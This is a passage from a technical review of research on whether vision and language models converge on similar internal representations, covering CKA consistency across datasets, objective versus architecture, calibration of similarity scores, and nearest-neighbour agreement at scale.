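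Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only when both records contain all the information about the event, and real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. They found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement between language and vision models, as expected if missing information limits agreement. The proof doesn't cover classification, which doesn't reward a network for learning how often things occur together.

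### Whether similarity holds from one dataset to another

Two models might represent raccoons alike and sunflowers differently, so a survey with one set of test images could give a misleading picture. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues tested their 64 vision models on 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to satellite images and medical scans. Their measure has two steps:

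1. For each dataset, they computed the CKA between every pair of models, which gives 2,016 similarity scores.
2. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset also tend to be most alike on the other.

Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). The relations between models therefore hold fairly well on new images, but not reliably enough to trust a single dataset.

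The correlation measures consistency, which is different from similarity. An invented example with two groups of three models illustrates the difference. The table gives CKA scores on flowers and on tissue samples for the three pairs of models in each group.

| Pair | Group 1, flowers | Group 1, tissue | Group 2, flowers | Group 2, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
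| A and C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| B and C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The models in group 1 become much less alike on tissue samples, but the order of the pairs and the gaps between them stay the same, so the consistency is 1. The models in group 2 are very similar on both datasets, but their small differences change order, so the consistency is −0.5.

Ciernik and colleagues found that image-text models such as CLIP were the most similar to one another, while self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities between image-text models and classifiers were the least consistent. Architecture had little effect on consistency, and model size had less effect than the training objective. The pattern also held with representational similarity analysis.

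Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers and image-text models overspecialise in the categories named in their labels or captions, while self-supervised models adapt better to unfamiliar images. But the self-supervised group is also unusually varied, with networks that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotated pictures alongside DINOv2. In such a group, some pairs of models will be far more alike than others on almost any dataset, which raises the correlation. Ciernik and colleagues also mention this variety as a possible explanation.

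Another test fits the second explanation. Ciernik and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer trained with each of the three kinds of objective, and compared these six models with each of the three groups. With ordinary CKA, all six had their most consistent relations with the self-supervised group, including the classifiers and the image-text models. This held for both architectures, but one would also expect it if the self-supervised group were simply the most varied.

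The survey only partly supports the idea that good models become alike. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy generally had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that this is because varied photographs with informative backgrounds can be classified in several ways.

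### The training data behind each objective

The list of models that Ciernik and colleagues provide shows how closely objective and data overlap.

| Objective | Trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | Trained on 142 to 700 million images | Trained on billions of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Images alone | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Images and text | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The image-text models share no training collection with the other two groups. They could resemble one another because they all match pictures to captions, because they all learned from huge collections of web images, or because 12 of the 14 are transformers. No statistical adjustment can fully separate these explanations, because the survey contains no CLIP model trained on ImageNet and no classifier trained on billions of images. Experiments that train CLIP and DINO on the same pictures avoid much of this problem.

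Classifiers and self-supervised models are easier to compare, because both groups include many networks trained on ImageNet-1k, though their other training settings still differ.

Ciernik and colleagues tested the effect of training data by comparing four architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scene images. Similarities between the scene-trained networks were more consistent. The test is small, since four networks form only six pairs. The labels also changed from objects to scenes, so the two sets of networks differed in objective as well as data.

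### A survey that points to architecture

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, concluded the opposite, that architecture is the main predictor of similarity. They compared convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, with transformers. The transformers formed a close cluster and the convolutional networks formed a looser one, with low similarity between the two clusters.

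Some of this is good evidence that architecture shapes what a model learns internally. The transformers included ViT and DeiT, which learned from class labels; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and CLIP, which learned from captions. Despite these differences, they resembled one another more than the label-trained transformers resembled label-trained ResNets.

But the sample and the measurements differ from those of Ciernik and colleagues in ways that could explain much of the conflict.

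| | Ciernik and colleagues | Sirikova and Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 convolutional networks and 40 transformers | Two ResNets in several versions and six transformers |
| Convolutional networks trained without class labels | 9 self-supervised, 2 image-text | None named, apart from untrained versions |
| Test images | 23 datasets | 5,000 enlarged images from CIFAR-10 |
| Layers | One per model, at or near the output | Activations from successive layers |
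| Measure of similarity | Mainly CKA, then its consistency across datasets | CKA and Procrustes, which finds the best rotation between two representations |

Sirikova and Chan's sample contains no convolutional network trained on captions, so they could not have found a cluster of convolutional and transformer models that share a caption objective. Some of their ResNets had random weights or were trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Differences in training could therefore account for part of the gap between the clusters.

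The choice of layers may matter even more. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found that the loss mainly affected a network's later layers, so the objective will seem to matter more when networks are compared near the output than when earlier layers are included.

Ciernik and colleagues found that CKA depends on the kind of image, and results on ImageNet were particularly inconsistent with those on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Sirikova and Chan used CIFAR-10 partly on the assumption that this dependence is small. CKA and Procrustes also disagreed for 4 of 21 pairs in the smaller survey, which is described as an initial application. That survey shows that architecture can matter a great deal, but it has too few combinations of objective and architecture to show which matters more.

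### Scores that rise with model size

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score as more similar even if their representations are unrelated. When a model has many activations per input and the test includes few inputs, some patterns match by chance. For independent random activations with a variance of 1, the expected total of the squared covariances between two models is

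$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of activations and $n$ is the number of inputs. The chance score for CKA therefore rises with the width of the models. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models offer more chances of a high one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images relative to the captions, and searched for the best pair of layers each time. They set a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

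$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the real score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is only 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions as in the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

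These problems should affect the survey of 64 vision models less, because Ciernik and colleagues used one layer per model and up to 10,000 images per dataset for CKA.

Shuffling doesn't account for similarity that exists before training. Untrained networks with similar architectures can preserve the structure of their inputs in similar ways, and this similarity disappears when the inputs no longer match. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity between language models to their shared transformer design, and concludes that training makes them less similar. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that the objective or the data made two models similar.

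### Neighbours among millions of images

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the hypothesis in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that 1,024 images are too few to show whether two models agree on details. If the set contains only a few cars, each car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both models. With millions of images, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make in a language model.

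Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. When the set grew from 1,024 to 15 million images, the average overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but the models shared almost no neighbours. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so high overlap is possible on sets of that size.

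One of these same-input pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. Their objectives and training data differ, but their neighbours matched far more often than those of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. Whether both models represent images mattered more here than whether they had the same objective.

Agreement held up when the number of neighbours grew with the set, staying at 1% of the items. For the original 1,024 images, that is about ten, the number Huh and colleagues used. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the original score and the local agreement that survived calibration reflect broad categories. Their tests on ImageNet support this. With detailed captions, vision and language models agreed 83% to 92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, which emphasises the broadest distinctions, but only 51% to 58% as much when measured by representational similarity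 analysis.

They also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement worse than their average did. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and on predicting Wikipedia text, the trend partly continued.

### Evidence for convergence since the original study

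Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Poor captions could hide improvements in the language models, because no model can recover details that a caption leaves out. Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind, so a rising trend is compatible with the large gap that Koepke and colleagues measured.

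*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calculates, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely maps these directions from language models onto those of vision models. Adding a word's rotated direction to some of the image patches of a vision-language model changed which object the model named, but only for the part of the image where the direction was added. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the rotated direction affects the output. However, a vision-language model has also learned from text, so the intervention doesn't show that a network trained only on images would respond in the same way.

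The strongest theoretical argument for convergence centers on the training objective. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks that learn to predict the representation of one view from another. They prove that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of input, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. If the pairs are less suitable, they prove only a limit on how far the representations can differ.

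Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction belongs to the same family of objectives but uses poor pairs, because two parts of a document often describe different things. This would explain why language models need so much scale before they begin to resemble vision models. The choice of pairs is part of the objective, as are the image alterations in SimCLR.

Their experiments support the prediction. Text models trained on text that accompanies web images came to resemble DINOv2 at a much smaller scale when the training pairs described the same scene. The benchmark again compared the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images, so the gain may be limited to broad categories. Repeating the comparison with millions of images would show whether better pairs also lead to agreement on finer details.
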